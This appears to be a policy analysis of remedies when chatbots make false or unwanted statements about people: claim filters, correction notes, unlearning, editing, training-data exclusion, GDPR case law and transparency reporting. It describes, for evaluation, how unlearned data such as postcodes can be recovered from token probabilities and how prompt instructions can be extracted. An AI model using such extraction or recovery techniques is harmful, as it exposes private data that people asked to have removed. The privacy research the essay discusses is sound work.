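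A more precise filter checks for a claim about a person. For the plumber, the operator would record his name, trade and town, and the claim that he lost his gas fitter's licence after an explosion. Software would first search each draft answer for the name, which takes very little computation. A second model would then check only the drafts containing the name, to judge whether they made the claim, in any wording, about the plumber from Ghent.

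If it did, the service could discard the draft and generate another. When a fabrication appears in 2% of answers, 98% of second drafts should be free of it, and the filter can check each new draft too. The user would see an ordinary answer instead of an error message.

Suppose such a filter misses 5% of false answers and wrongly stops one harmless answer in a thousand. For Jan Peeters, it would let through one false answer every 25 years and stop about 16 harmless ones a year, compared with nearly 16,000 for the name filter. The real error rates would depend on the claim, because "convicted of fraud" is fairly easy to recognise and an insinuation such as "customers have had reasons to worry about his gas work" is harder.

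The filter also fails when the name and the claim appear in different places. A user might ask about "the plumber we discussed" and get an answer that never names him, so the filter has to check the whole conversation. It has to work in every language the service offers. It also has to hold back text until a sentence is complete, or the user may read the accusation before it disappears, much as ChatGPT's users saw half an answer about David Mayer.

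The operator must also keep a list of people and the worst things its model has produced about them. If that list leaked, it would do more harm than most of the answers it was meant to prevent. The operator should restrict access to it and record only what the filter needs.

Despite these problems, this is the best general remedy for generated statements. It is almost as narrow as delisting, and an operator can remove it in a minute. Verifying it is harder than checking that a link is gone, because it takes a series of test questions, but the operator knows exactly what to test for.

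### Supplying a correction when the model answers

The operator can try to improve a bad answer instead of blocking it, by adding a note to the model's input whenever a question concerns the person. The model then generates its answer with the note as context, as it would with a retrieved page.

A note works best when the model has confused two people. It could explain that two men are called Joris Velmaat, that one is a plumber in Ghent, and that newspaper reports of a fraud conviction concern the other, a former car dealer in Antwerp. If the user has not made clear which man they mean, the model can ask. The AI Overviews in the Munich case eventually included a warning of this sort. A note is also the remedy closest to the supplementary statement that the GDPR allows for incomplete data.

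A note correcting a fabrication needs more careful wording. "Velmaat did not cause an explosion in 2019" puts the explosion into the model's input, where it can easily reach the answer. "Velmaat holds a valid gas fitter's licence" corrects the record without repeating the story. Notes are a bad way to suppress an old conviction, because an instruction to leave it out has to mention it, and a user may be able to get the model to reveal its instructions. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) lists such leaks as a drawback of prompt-based methods, and also notes that these methods use up the limited amount of text a model can take in. The second drawback should matter little if the software adds a short note only when the person comes up.

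The model may still produce the false claim despite a correction note, so an operator should also use a claim filter, at least for serious accusations.

### Unlearning: the objective

Unlike the remedies discussed so far, unlearning changes the model's weights. Ideally, it would produce the model that the developer would have got by training from the start without certain data. Retraining a large model for each request would be far too expensive, so researchers try to approximate that result with a little extra training.

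Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. The usual loss for a single word is −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability. If the training text reads "Joris Velmaat went to prison for fraud" and the model gives "fraud" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that word is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2.

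To unlearn the statement, the developer turns this process around for a "forget set" of sentences and keeps it the normal way round for a "retain set". In simplified form, the extra training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

*F* − *λK*

*F* is the average loss on the forget set, and *K* is the average loss on the retain set. The number *λ* sets how much weight the developer gives to protecting the retained material. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this formula, in which the second term can also measure how far the model's answers on the retain set differ from its original answers.

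*F* has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it by making "fraud" less likely, and these adjustments also change the model's answers about other things. The simplest method, gradient ascent, uses *F* alone and often ruins the model. Gradient difference adds the second term. Negative preference optimization makes smaller adjustments as the unwanted answer becomes less likely than in the original model.

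Even perfect unlearning would be the wrong goal for a fabrication. The training text contains no sentence about Velmaat's explosion, so there is nothing to remove, and retraining would produce the same model. The developer could still raise the loss on the false sentence, but this would add no information about Velmaat, and the model might well generate another false story.

### Unlearning: what happened in tests

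*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests unlearning on facts about real people. It gives the model one fact about an unnamed "subject" and has it choose which of several other facts belongs to the same person, whereas most tests name the person. A model that has unlearned Elon Musk, for instance, should no longer be able to link the Hyperloop to Neuralink through him.

They trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to unlearn Musk. The forget set was 300 questions and answers about him, and the retain set covered people related to him and general material. They tested each model only on questions that its original version had answered correctly by identifying him, so the starting score was 100% in every column.

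| Model and method | Linked facts still correct | Reasoning text named Musk | Facts about related people still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen, negative preference optimization | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 40% | 2.5% | 52% |
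| Llama, negative preference optimization | 35% | 36.4% | 36.5% |

Qwen kept well over half of the linked facts about Musk and lost about a quarter of what it had got right about other people. Llama lost more of the facts about Musk, but only by also losing about half or more of what it had got right about other people. This is a serious drawback for anyone whose name happens to appear near the requester's in the training text.

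Maharjan and Liu go a little too far in concluding that unlearning amounts to a superficial output filter. Their questions are multiple choice, so the model only has to pick the right answer from a list. It has no such list when a user asks an open question. On direct questions, negative preference optimization cut Qwen's overlap with the correct answers by nearly two-thirds, although the other two methods reduced it by only about a tenth. Their result is much better evidence that unlearning does not remove information than that ordinary users will see that information.

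A repeat of the test used negative preference optimization on people from technology, tennis and film. For popular figures, the reasoning text still contained the name in over 74% of cases. For little-known figures it never did, but the models still answered 60–90% of the questions correctly. The little-known group is closer to private individuals, but still not very close, since everyone in it had a Wikipedia article of at least 15 sentences.

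Zaradoukas and colleagues tried a gentler method. During training, the model generates several answers to each question and is rewarded for those that contain none of up to 50 terms associated with the person. They tested the method on RWKU, a benchmark that *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as having 13,131 test questions about 200 well-known people. Some of the questions use tricks such as role-play or a switch of language to draw out the information. The method kept 98% of the model's general usefulness, but its unlearning effectiveness was only 11%. In these two studies, a developer could preserve the model's usefulness or suppress information about the person, but not do both well. The reward also depends on particular words, so a model could earn it by paraphrasing the information.

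#### Recovering what a model has unlearned

Hu and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise these details. Because the data was invented, they knew exactly what unlearning should remove. After unlearning, the model typically answered questions about the selected postcodes with nonsense.

They then looked at the probabilities behind the nonsense. At each position in the postcode, they considered only letters and digits and picked the *least* likely one. For one method, this recovered up to 97% of the postcodes, because unlearning had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the list, where they were as easy to find as they had been at the top.

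A figure from Maharjan and Liu supports the same conclusion. After gradient ascent, Llama's perplexity on the material about Musk rose to 48 billion from about 2.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Llama has about 128,000 tokens to choose from, so it had become far less likely to produce the right words than if it had picked at random.

Someone using a chatbot normally can't see the probabilities of unlikely characters, so this attack mainly threatens models whose weights the developer has released. A result for memorised postcodes also may not apply to a fact that appeared once in a newspaper. But an operator that tells a regulator it has erased someone's address should expect the regulator to try a similar attack.

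These results support the argument in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) that removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs are different goals, and that success at one does not guarantee the other. The methods have changed since, but an operator still has to decide which of the two to promise.

#### Editing a single fact

Developers can also try to change one association directly. According to Staufer, they find the layers or groups of numbers that contribute most to a particular fact and alter only those. This seems ideal for a complaint about one sentence.

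Knowledge editing can have bizarre side effects, though. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model's texts before and after editing. For one group of prompts about entertainers, the original model mostly gave film and television roles. The edited model often described its subjects as exiles, prisoners or assassination victims, and credited some of them with unrelated prizes. This pattern comes from an automated comparison on one group of prompts, so it doesn't show how common such damage is. But if an operator corrected a false claim that someone had a conviction, and the edited model then described several actors as prisoners, the operator would face more complaints than before.

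For now, operators should not offer unlearning or editing as the standard remedy for an individual complaint. Either may be worth trying on a large batch of sensitive data, such as a leaked patient register in the training text, if the developer can test the result thoroughly and would keep a filter in place anyway.

### Leaving data out of the next model

A developer can also remove material about a person before training the next model. OpenAI promised something like this to the Dutch complainant whose case went to the Irish regulator. Removing it then takes little effort and avoids the damage unlearning does. The removal takes effect only when the new model replaces the old one, so the person needs a filter in the meantime.

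Removing text suits true information that is private or out of date, such as an address or the dealer's conviction, provided the developer finds enough of the copies. A search for an address will miss few of them. Removing everything that matches a common name will delete text about hundreds of other people, and will still miss a page that refers only to "the garden centre's new employee".

Removing training text about a person can make false statements about him more likely. Suppose the training text contains three pages about the plumber and five about the dealer's trial. If the developer removes the plumber's three pages at his request, everything left under the name "Joris Velmaat" is about fraud, and the next model is more likely to describe him as a fraudster. Fabrications could also become more frequent, because models guess most about people who appear rarely in their training text.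 Someone in the plumber's position is usually better off if the developer adds accurate pages about him.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

Even if a filter stops the false statement, the requester may still want the information removed from the model. Whether the law entitles them to that depends on whether the model's weights contain personal data, and European regulators disagree about this.

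The Hamburg data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not contain personal data. A model's software splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights capture how such fragments relate across the training text. In the authority's view, neither the fragments nor these relations point to a particular person, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number. It acknowledged that researchers have extracted personal information from models. But EU law counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort, and the authority thought such attacks might fail on both grounds.

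On this view, people's rights cover only what goes into the AI system and what comes out, so a good output filter would fully satisfy a request.

The European Data Protection Board took the opposing view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, which has authorities examine each model separately. According to the IAPP's summary, an operator that calls its model anonymous must show that the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the training text, through attacks or ordinary questions, is "insignificant". National authorities must take "utmost account" of such an opinion, according to slides from the Board's secretariat (2025). Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), has also stated that models can reproduce personal information verbatim.

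The Hamburg paper is right that a model is not a database, but its argument about fragments would also imply that a text file can't contain personal data, because a file consists of codes for single letters, none of which refers to anyone. Text files clearly can contain personal data. The authority also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the whole training text. That is true, but a person who objects to one fact doesn't care about the rest of the text.

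Extracting a fact does not always require an attack, either. Staufer's test compared the probabilities of ordinary sentences. For well-known people, a mid-sized model, Llama 3.1-8B, ranked the true value first for at least one wording in more than 80% of cases across all five kinds of fact tested. A stricter measure, the share of wordings that succeeded, gave 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. These were basic facts such as occupation and place of birth, and the figures would presumably be lower still for private individuals. The answer may therefore differ from person to person, which favours the Board's case-by-case approach over Hamburg's general rule.

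The Board's test also makes unlearning harder to rely on. If an auditor can recover nearly all the postcodes from a model that has supposedly unlearned them, the likelihood of extraction is not insignificant.

The dispute about weights matters much less for fabrications. The explosion was never in the training text, so there is nothing to extract, and both regulators accept that the output can be personal data. Even if a person wins the dispute over a true fact, nobody can reliably remove that one fact from the weights. The GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to deal with inaccurate data, and today a claim filter plus exclusion from the next training run is probably the most an authority could reasonably demand for a single person.

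### How far a remedy should reach

#### Countries

In 2015 the CNIL ordered Google to apply its delistings to every version of its search engine worldwide. It fined Google €100,000 after the company limited them to its European versions and offered to block access from the requester's country. In *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17, September 2019), the CJEU held that EU law requires delisting across the member states but not worldwide. The operator must also take measures that prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching the links through a search on the name. The Court reasoned that many countries outside the EU have no right to delisting or balance privacy against access to information differently. It left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting where their own law allows it.

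That reasoning applies only to true statements. A reader in Texas may have a stronger legal claim to know about the dealer's conviction than one in Antwerp, so an operator can reasonably limit the remedy to users in the EU. But no country's public has an interest in being told about an explosion that never happened, so the operator should remove false statements everywhere. The Munich injunction in effect required this, since it had no territorial limit.

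The choice of remedy also affects how easily it can be limited to certain countries. An operator can easily turn on a filter in only some countries, but changing a model's weights affects everyone who uses that model, unless the operator runs a separate one for Europe.

#### Wording

A court order against one sentence would be nearly useless if the model could rephrase it. In October 2019, the CJEU considered a similar problem in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18). A Facebook user had posted insults about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. The Court held that a national court may order a hosting company to remove identical posts and also "equivalent" ones, whose message is essentially unchanged. The order must specify what to look for, such as the person's name and the circumstances of the original violation, and differences in wording must not require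 the company to make an independent assessment. EU law did not prevent such an order from applying worldwide.

The Court was interpreting rules for companies that host other people's posts, and the Munich court denied Google that status for its AI Overviews. An operator that counts as the author may therefore have to do more. Still, the Court's judgment is a good guide for writing a claim filter. "Lost his licence after an explosion" and "was struck off following a blast at a customer's house" are the same accusation. "Has a poor safety record" may or may not be, so software should pass it to a reviewer.

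#### Other companies and released weights

A successful request binds only the operator that received it. OpenAI tells requesters to contact other platforms separately, and the plumber might have to send the same complaint to five or six companies, each with its own form. The same is true of search engines, but one company dominates the European search market.

One company's AI product may be built on another company's model. According to Willison, the name filter in 2024 affected ChatGPT's consumer apps but not the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Someone who complained successfully about ChatGPT could still have found the same false claim in a recruitment tool built on the same model. A developer that has confirmed that a claim is false should offer the filter to its business customers too, or at least tell them about the problem.

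Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients of personal data when it corrects or erases that data, unless doing so is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It is unclear whether a company that uses someone else's model is a "recipient". For a company that holds a copy of the weights, the answer may depend on whether weights contain personal data, which is disputed.

A developer can't recall a model's weights once it has released them for anyone to download. It can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the old one, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out any filter. Developers therefore need to exclude sensitive material before release, because the only practical course afterwards is to complain to each company that offers the model to the public.

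#### New models

A replacement model has new weights, so the effects of unlearning are lost unless the developer repeats it. Filters and corrections are separate from the model and can carry over, but someone has to remember to connect them to the new model.

The operator should keep the test questions from every complaint it grants and run them on each new model before release. Detecting a 2% error rate with 95% confidence takes 149 trials per complaint, so 10,000 granted complaints would require about 1.5 million answers, which software can generate and check without human help. The operator should run the tests with the filters on, to see what users would see, and with them off, to find out whether the new model still produces the claims people complained about.

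An operator has no good reason to remove a filter for a false claim, even if a new model passes with the filter off, because a filter that never finds anything is almost no burden to keep and the next model may bring the claim back. For a true but old fact, the remedy should last only as long as the reasons for it. If the dealer goes back to selling cars, the operator should be able to lift the block on his conviction the same day, which it could not do if it had tried to remove the conviction from the model's weights.

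### Matching the remedy to the statement

The table uses the two men called Joris Velmaat and assumes that the operator has already decided whether the request is justified.

| Kind of output | Example | Main remedy | Useful addition | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and current | A customer is suing the plumber's firm | Usually none | Add the date, the source and the current state of the case | Any filter |
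| True but old or intrusive | The dealer's twelve-year-old conviction, or either man's medical history | Drop the page from retrieval for questions about the person, and filter the claim | Leave the material out of the next training run | A note to the model that repeats the fact |
| Conflation | The plumber went to prison for the dealer's fraud | A correction that tells the two men apart | A claim filter that applies only to the plumber | A name filter, or removing the plumber's own pages from training |
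| Fabrication | The plumber lost his licence after an explosion | A claim filter that covers equivalent wording in all countries | A positive correction, such as proof of a valid licence | Unlearning, or a correction that repeats the story |

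## Checking the decisions: appeals, publishers and public reporting

A requester who is refused knows it and can appeal. When an operator wrongly grants a request, it harms readers who might have looked for the information, and they usually do not know it is missing. Appeals therefore mostly catch wrongful refusals.

### Who can challenge a delisting decision

After a refusal, a requester can complain to a data protection authority for free or go to court. Costeja González went to the Spanish authority, while NT1 and NT2 sued Google in the English High Court. Either side can then challenge the authority's decision in court.

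Lawsuits are expensive and often disappointing. In Italy, a well-known lawyer challenged Google's refusal to delist up to the Supreme Court and lost, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), the law firm that represented Google. He had argued that the dismissal of criminal proceedings against him automatically entitled him to delisting, because the court registry had added a note to the record.

Even a requester who wins may get no money. In decision 6433 of 18 March 2026, the same court held that late delisting does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation. *The right to be forgotten and Google delisting*, by the law firm Canella Camaiora, explains that claimants must prove that they suffered damage and that the delay caused it. Private individuals with no prospect of damages will struggle to pay a lawyer, so most will depend on the regulator.

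Nobody appears to have published a Europe-wide count of how often regulators overrule Google. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE told regulators that they confirm most of the refusals they review, but it gave no numbers. A count would help, but it would cover only refusals, because requesters have no reason to appeal against the three million delistings that Google has granted. Google caught the forged acquittal, for example, only because the forger made another request.

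In October 2026 a court in Milan ruled on Google's procedure rather than a single refusal, in a collective action brought by members of an association called Algopolio. The court gave Google until 15 November to let requesters send supporting documents and to explain refusals in terms they can understand, according to Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google* (2026). Google's reviewers had accepted documents in at least some earlier cases, including the forged one, so the order presumably concerns how routinely requesters can send them.

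In Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026), one of the claimants' lawyers interprets the ruling as requiring individual rather than automated procedures. Google said that dedicated teams examine each case meticulously and that it would appeal. If the ruling is upheld on appeal, AI operators in Italy will have trouble defending template answers like the one noyb says Holmen received from OpenAI.

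### Whether to tell the publisher

A publisher is in the best position to spot a wrongful delisting because it knows the story and may know, for example, that the requester has just decided to run for mayor. Google used to notify a site's owner when it delisted one of the site's pages. It sent the URL but not the requester's name (Xue, Magno and colleagues, *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, 2016). Several British news organisations then published lists of their delisted links.

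European regulators disliked these notices from the start. In its 2014 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party found no legal basis for sending them routinely, but said a search engine could contact a publisher before deciding a difficult case.

In March 2020 the Swedish data protection authority fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, for interpreting one of the authority's delisting orders too narrowly and carrying out another too slowly. The authority also objected to Google notifying site owners when it delisted their pages. A site owner who learned which link had been removed could often work out who had asked, and could move the page to a new address where Google would list it again. Google's request form warned that the company might notify the site, which the authority thought could deter people from asking. A Stockholm court reduced the fine to 52 million kronor later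 that year.

The Spanish authority fined Google €10 million in May 2022 for passing people's requests to Lumen, an American database that collects demands to remove online material so that the public can study them. The information could include the requester's identity, email address and reasons, along with the URL. The authority found that Google had no legal basis for sharing it, and that putting an erasure request into a public database defeats the purpose of the request.

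The Spanish decision is easier to defend than the Swedish one. Researchers can study removals without requesters' email addresses, so Google could have given Lumen much less information. But a publisher can't object to a delisting unless it knows which page is affected, and knowing the page may be enough to identify the requester. If operators stop sending notices, they need another way to discover their mistakes.

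### How outsiders identified requesters

Xue and colleagues showed that outsiders can study delistings with little more than publishers' own lists. They collected 283 delisted articles from the lists that British media had published by December 2015: 167 from the BBC, 75 from the Telegraph, 37 from the Daily Mail and 4 from the Guardian. Many concerned sexual offences, murder, drugs or financial misconduct.

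Because delisting affects only searches that include the requester's name, the researchers could identify the requester by testing each name in an article. They used software to extract the names, about two per article on average, and searched Google's British site for each name together with the article's title. The requester was the person whose name did not bring up the article. They checked each result on google.com, where delisted links were still visible at the time.

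The researchers identified 80 requesters, who accounted for 103 of the 283 articles. They think the other 180 articles very likely did not name the requester. Google's figures make this plausible, since the largest group of delistings was pages on which reviewers could not find the requester's name.

Xue and colleagues then tried to find delisted articles that were not on any existing list. They searched the website of the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* for 37 crime-related words and collected 85,123 article addresses. After filtering out famous people, common names and foreign news, they had 4,164 articles and 6,410 article-name pairs. They searched Google for every pair and found two articles that appeared in a search for the title but not in a search that included a particular person's name.

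The test found only two articles, and it cannot show how many others it missed. The researchers estimate that someone who got around Google's limits on automated searches could find 30–40% of delisted media links across the EU. This is a guess based mainly on their success rate with the British articles, which they already knew Google had delisted. They reported their findings to Google and did not publish the names.

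The researchers also looked for a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws more attention to it. They compared Google searches for the requesters and Twitter mentions of them in the two months before and after a news organisation republished the link. Google had search data for only 22 of the 80 requesters, and searches rose for 10 and fell for 12. Twitter mentions rose for 20 and fell for 24. Most requesters therefore got no extra attention, but a few had large increases, which may be due to chance. The news organisations had published only the links, and the researchers expect that publishing names could have had a much stronger effect.

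#### The same test on a chatbot

Someone could take a newspaper's old court reports, ask a chatbot about each trial, and note which defendants it names. If it named nearly all of them but described the Antwerp odometer fraudster only as "a car dealer", the tester could infer that he had probably asked for his name to be removed. Leaving out his name would protect him from casual users but expose him to anyone who ran this test. To prevent that, the operator would have to leave out the names of all private individuals in old and minor cases, whether or not they had complained. The chatbot would then give users fewer names, though they could still find them in the newspaper.

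Comparing a filtered chatbot with an unfiltered copy of the same model would also reveal who had made requests, much as comparing Google's British site with google.com did. This was possible in 2024 because OpenAI's name filter affected ChatGPT but not the interface that other companies used. A fabrication is harder to find because there is no court report to start from, so without an unfiltered copy an attacker would have to guess both the person and the accusation.

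### A company acting as judge

In May 2015, a year after the CJEU's judgment, 80 academics published an open letter to Google. They disagreed about whether the judgment was right, but they all asked for aggregate data on the kinds of requests Google granted and refused and the sources of the pages, along with the guidelines its reviewers followed. They argued that the public should be able to find out how a platform uses its power over what people can easily read.

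The more basic objection behind the letter is that a private company is making a decision that, in a democracy, normally belongs to a judge. The company weighs two fundamental rights against each other out of public view, usually without hearing from the publisher.

Having courts decide delisting requests would be expensive but not impossible, although the usual objection is that no court could handle the volume. Google received 177,000 requests in 2024. A judge who decided five every working day, for 200 days a year, would decide 1,000, so one company's requests would take up 177 of Europe's tens of thousands of judges. However, five a day leaves no time for hearings, and someone whose home address is on display cannot wait months for one.

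It makes more sense for the company to decide first and for regulators and courts to correct its mistakes, provided outsiders can see enough of its decisions to know when something is going wrong. The academics' request was therefore reasonable even if one accepts Google's role. Google later published much of the data they wanted in its 2019 study, but outsiders cannot check it.

The objection is stronger for AI operators because they judge complaints about text their own models wrote, whereas Google's reviewers judge pages written by other people. An operator that admits its model fabricated a crime may be giving the complainant evidence for a lawsuit. It may also be tempted to block anything that draws a complaint, because blocking takes little effort and the readers who lose information will never know.

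### What OpenAI's published figures cover

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives the number of privacy requests that the company received from users worldwide in 2024:

| Type of request | Received | Completed in whole or in part | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 1,633,986 | 1,633,452 | 534 | 0.03% |
| Deletion | 751,976 | 739,248 | 12,728 | 1.7% |
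| Correction | 76,626 | 75,560 | 1,066 | 1.4% |

In all three categories, OpenAI took less than 72 hours on average to respond. The only example it gives of a reason for denying a request is that it could not verify the account.

OpenAI's reporting has no category for complaints about what ChatGPT tells other people about someone. Most of the 76,626 corrections probably concern users' own account details, since OpenAI took three days each and denied only one in seventy. Google took a median of six days per URL and refused about half, even though its reviewers could open the page in dispute. OpenAI is unlikely to have resolved tens of thousands of similar disputes in half the time with so few denials.

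Some complaints about ChatGPT's answers may still be in these totals, since people file them through the same privacy portal. Even if the corrections and deletions included 5,000 such complaints and OpenAI had refused them all, the table could look the same. The figures are therefore no evidence of how OpenAI treats people like Holmen.

### The Italian fine and its annulment

On 2 November 2024, the Italian data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, the most serious attempt so far to enforce data protection law against a chatbot. The reasons were a data breach that OpenAI had not reported to the authority, its failure to properly identify a legal basis for training, poor privacy information, missing age checks, and an information campaign that fell short of the authority's earlier order. Inaccurate answers were not among the reasons.

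When a company has its only or main EU establishment in one country, that country's regulator normally leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI set up an Irish company in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority believed it could still punish violations that had ended before that date.

Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's challenge, disagreed. It held that the case belongs to whichever regulator is responsible when the final decision is made, so the Italian authority should have transferred all of it. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board said the problem arises "mainly" with continuing violations. The authority read this as excluding violations that were already over, but the court thought the word "mainly" implied that they were included. The court added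 that if responsibility depended on the type of violation, a judge would have to examine the merits before knowing which regulator could act. It did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish regulator can take up the allegations against OpenAI. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order on OpenAI?* (2026) expects it to do so. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there. If it has none, no regulator could punish that conduct. The same analysis warns that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could escape investigations by a dozen European authorities by opening an EU office.

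No report of an appeal has appeared. Garante Privacy's web page for the decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), now holds only a notice that the authority has "temporarily" removed the text. That word may mean that the authority hopes to revive the case, but it is weak evidence.

The annulment changes less than the headlines suggested for someone complaining about a false answer, because the accuracy issue had already gone to Ireland. The judgment also mentions two exceptions that might help a private individual. A national authority can take urgent temporary measures, and it can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country. A false statement about one plumber in Ghent arguably fits the second exception, although the GDPR lets the lead regulator take over such a case.

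In July 2026 Italy also imposed a €158,000 fine on the operator of Character.AI, where users chat with virtual characters, according to Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). The reasons included inadequate privacy information, a late risk assessment and weak protection for minors. As with OpenAI, the fine did not concern false statements about people.

#### What regulators obtained without fines

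Regulators have had more success by putting pressure on companies. In March 2023 the Italian authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) lists the conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to tell non-users that it might be training on their data, give them a way to have data corrected or erased, and add an age check for Italian users. Within weeks it had introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Part of the procedure for complaining about ChatGPT today therefore comes from the regulator's action, although its fine against OpenAI did not stand.

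In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed the plans almost a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object, and filters on its models' output. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

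Most of these changes concern what goes into training, and they do little for someone whose name the model attaches to an invented crime. A negotiated settlement also leaves the next operator without a published ruling on how to judge a disputed statement.

### What a model operator should publish

A useful public report would contain six sets of figures, none of which OpenAI's table provides:

| What to report | Why outsiders need it | Risk of identifying people |
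|---|---|---|
| Requests by kind of output: true but unwanted, conflation or fabrication | To see whether people mainly object to their past or to the model's mistakes | Low, unless the operator also splits them by subject and small country |
| Grant rate for each kind | To tell a change in standards from a change in complaints | Low, with the same exception |
| Remedy used | A "granted" request may mean one filtered claim or a block on everyone with the name | Low for totals, very high for lists of filtered names |
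| Recurrence after the remedy | A false claim can return with a new model or a new wording | Low for totals, high for the test prompts |
| Wrongful blocks found | Readers and namesakes rarely know that they should complain | Moderate, because an example may point to the requester |
| Reversals by regulators and courts | To see how often an independent body disagrees | Moderate, because there are few cases and some judgments are public |

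Separate grant rates matter because an overall rate can mislead. Suppose an operator grants 95% of complaints about fabrications and 30% of complaints about true statements. If the two kinds of complaint are equally common, its overall rate is 62.5%. If fabrications grow to 80% of complaints, the overall rate rises to 82%, but this suggests that the model is fabricating more, not that the operator has become more generous.

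The operator should report both how many granted complaints had the false claim recur and how often it recurred in each. For example, if the operator reruns the tests for 1,000 granted complaints, with 149 questions each, and finds the false claim in 30 of the 149,000 answers, the overall error rate is only 0.02%. But if all 30 answers concern the same person, the remedy has failed in about a fifth of that person's tests.

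The operator has to look actively for wrongful blocks. It could have people check a random sample of the answers its filters stopped, to see whether each one contained the disputed claim about the right person. If 30 of 500 sampled blocks were wrong, and the filters had stopped 50,000 answers that year, about 3,000 were probably wrong, with a margin of error of roughly 1,000. This check would catch a filter that blocks answers about other people with the car dealer's name, an error no requester would report.

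People with strong cases are more likely to appeal a refusal, so if regulators overturn 20 of 100 appealed refusals, that does not mean a fifth of all refusals were wrong. The operator should publish the number of refusals, appeals and decided appeals alongside the number of reversals.

#### Keeping the report from exposing requesters

Small numbers can identify people. If an operator reports that one person in Luxembourg complained about an invented sexual offence in the first half of the year, that person's colleagues may be able to guess who it was. The operator could hide any number below ten, but readers can sometimes recover it by subtraction. If Luxembourg's total is 32 and the other categories add up to 31, the hidden number is 1. The operator therefore has to hide a second category or combine Luxembourg with other countries.

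Examples show how reviewers apply the rules, but they are also the riskiest part of a public report. "A plumber in Ghent whom the model accused of causing an explosion" lets Velmaat's customers recognize him and learn the story he wanted to suppress. The operator should change the trade, the town and the accusation, and say that it has done so.

Totals and disguised examples still won't show whether individual decisions were right. The operator should let an independent reviewer, bound by confidentiality, read a random sample of complete files, including both granted and refused requests, and publish how often they disagreed with the operator. The reviewer could contact a publisher when a case depends on facts that only the publisher knows, so the operator would not need to notify every site. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of very large search engines,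 a category that now includes ChatGPT. But those audits check compliance with that Act and would not normally reopen a decision about one person.
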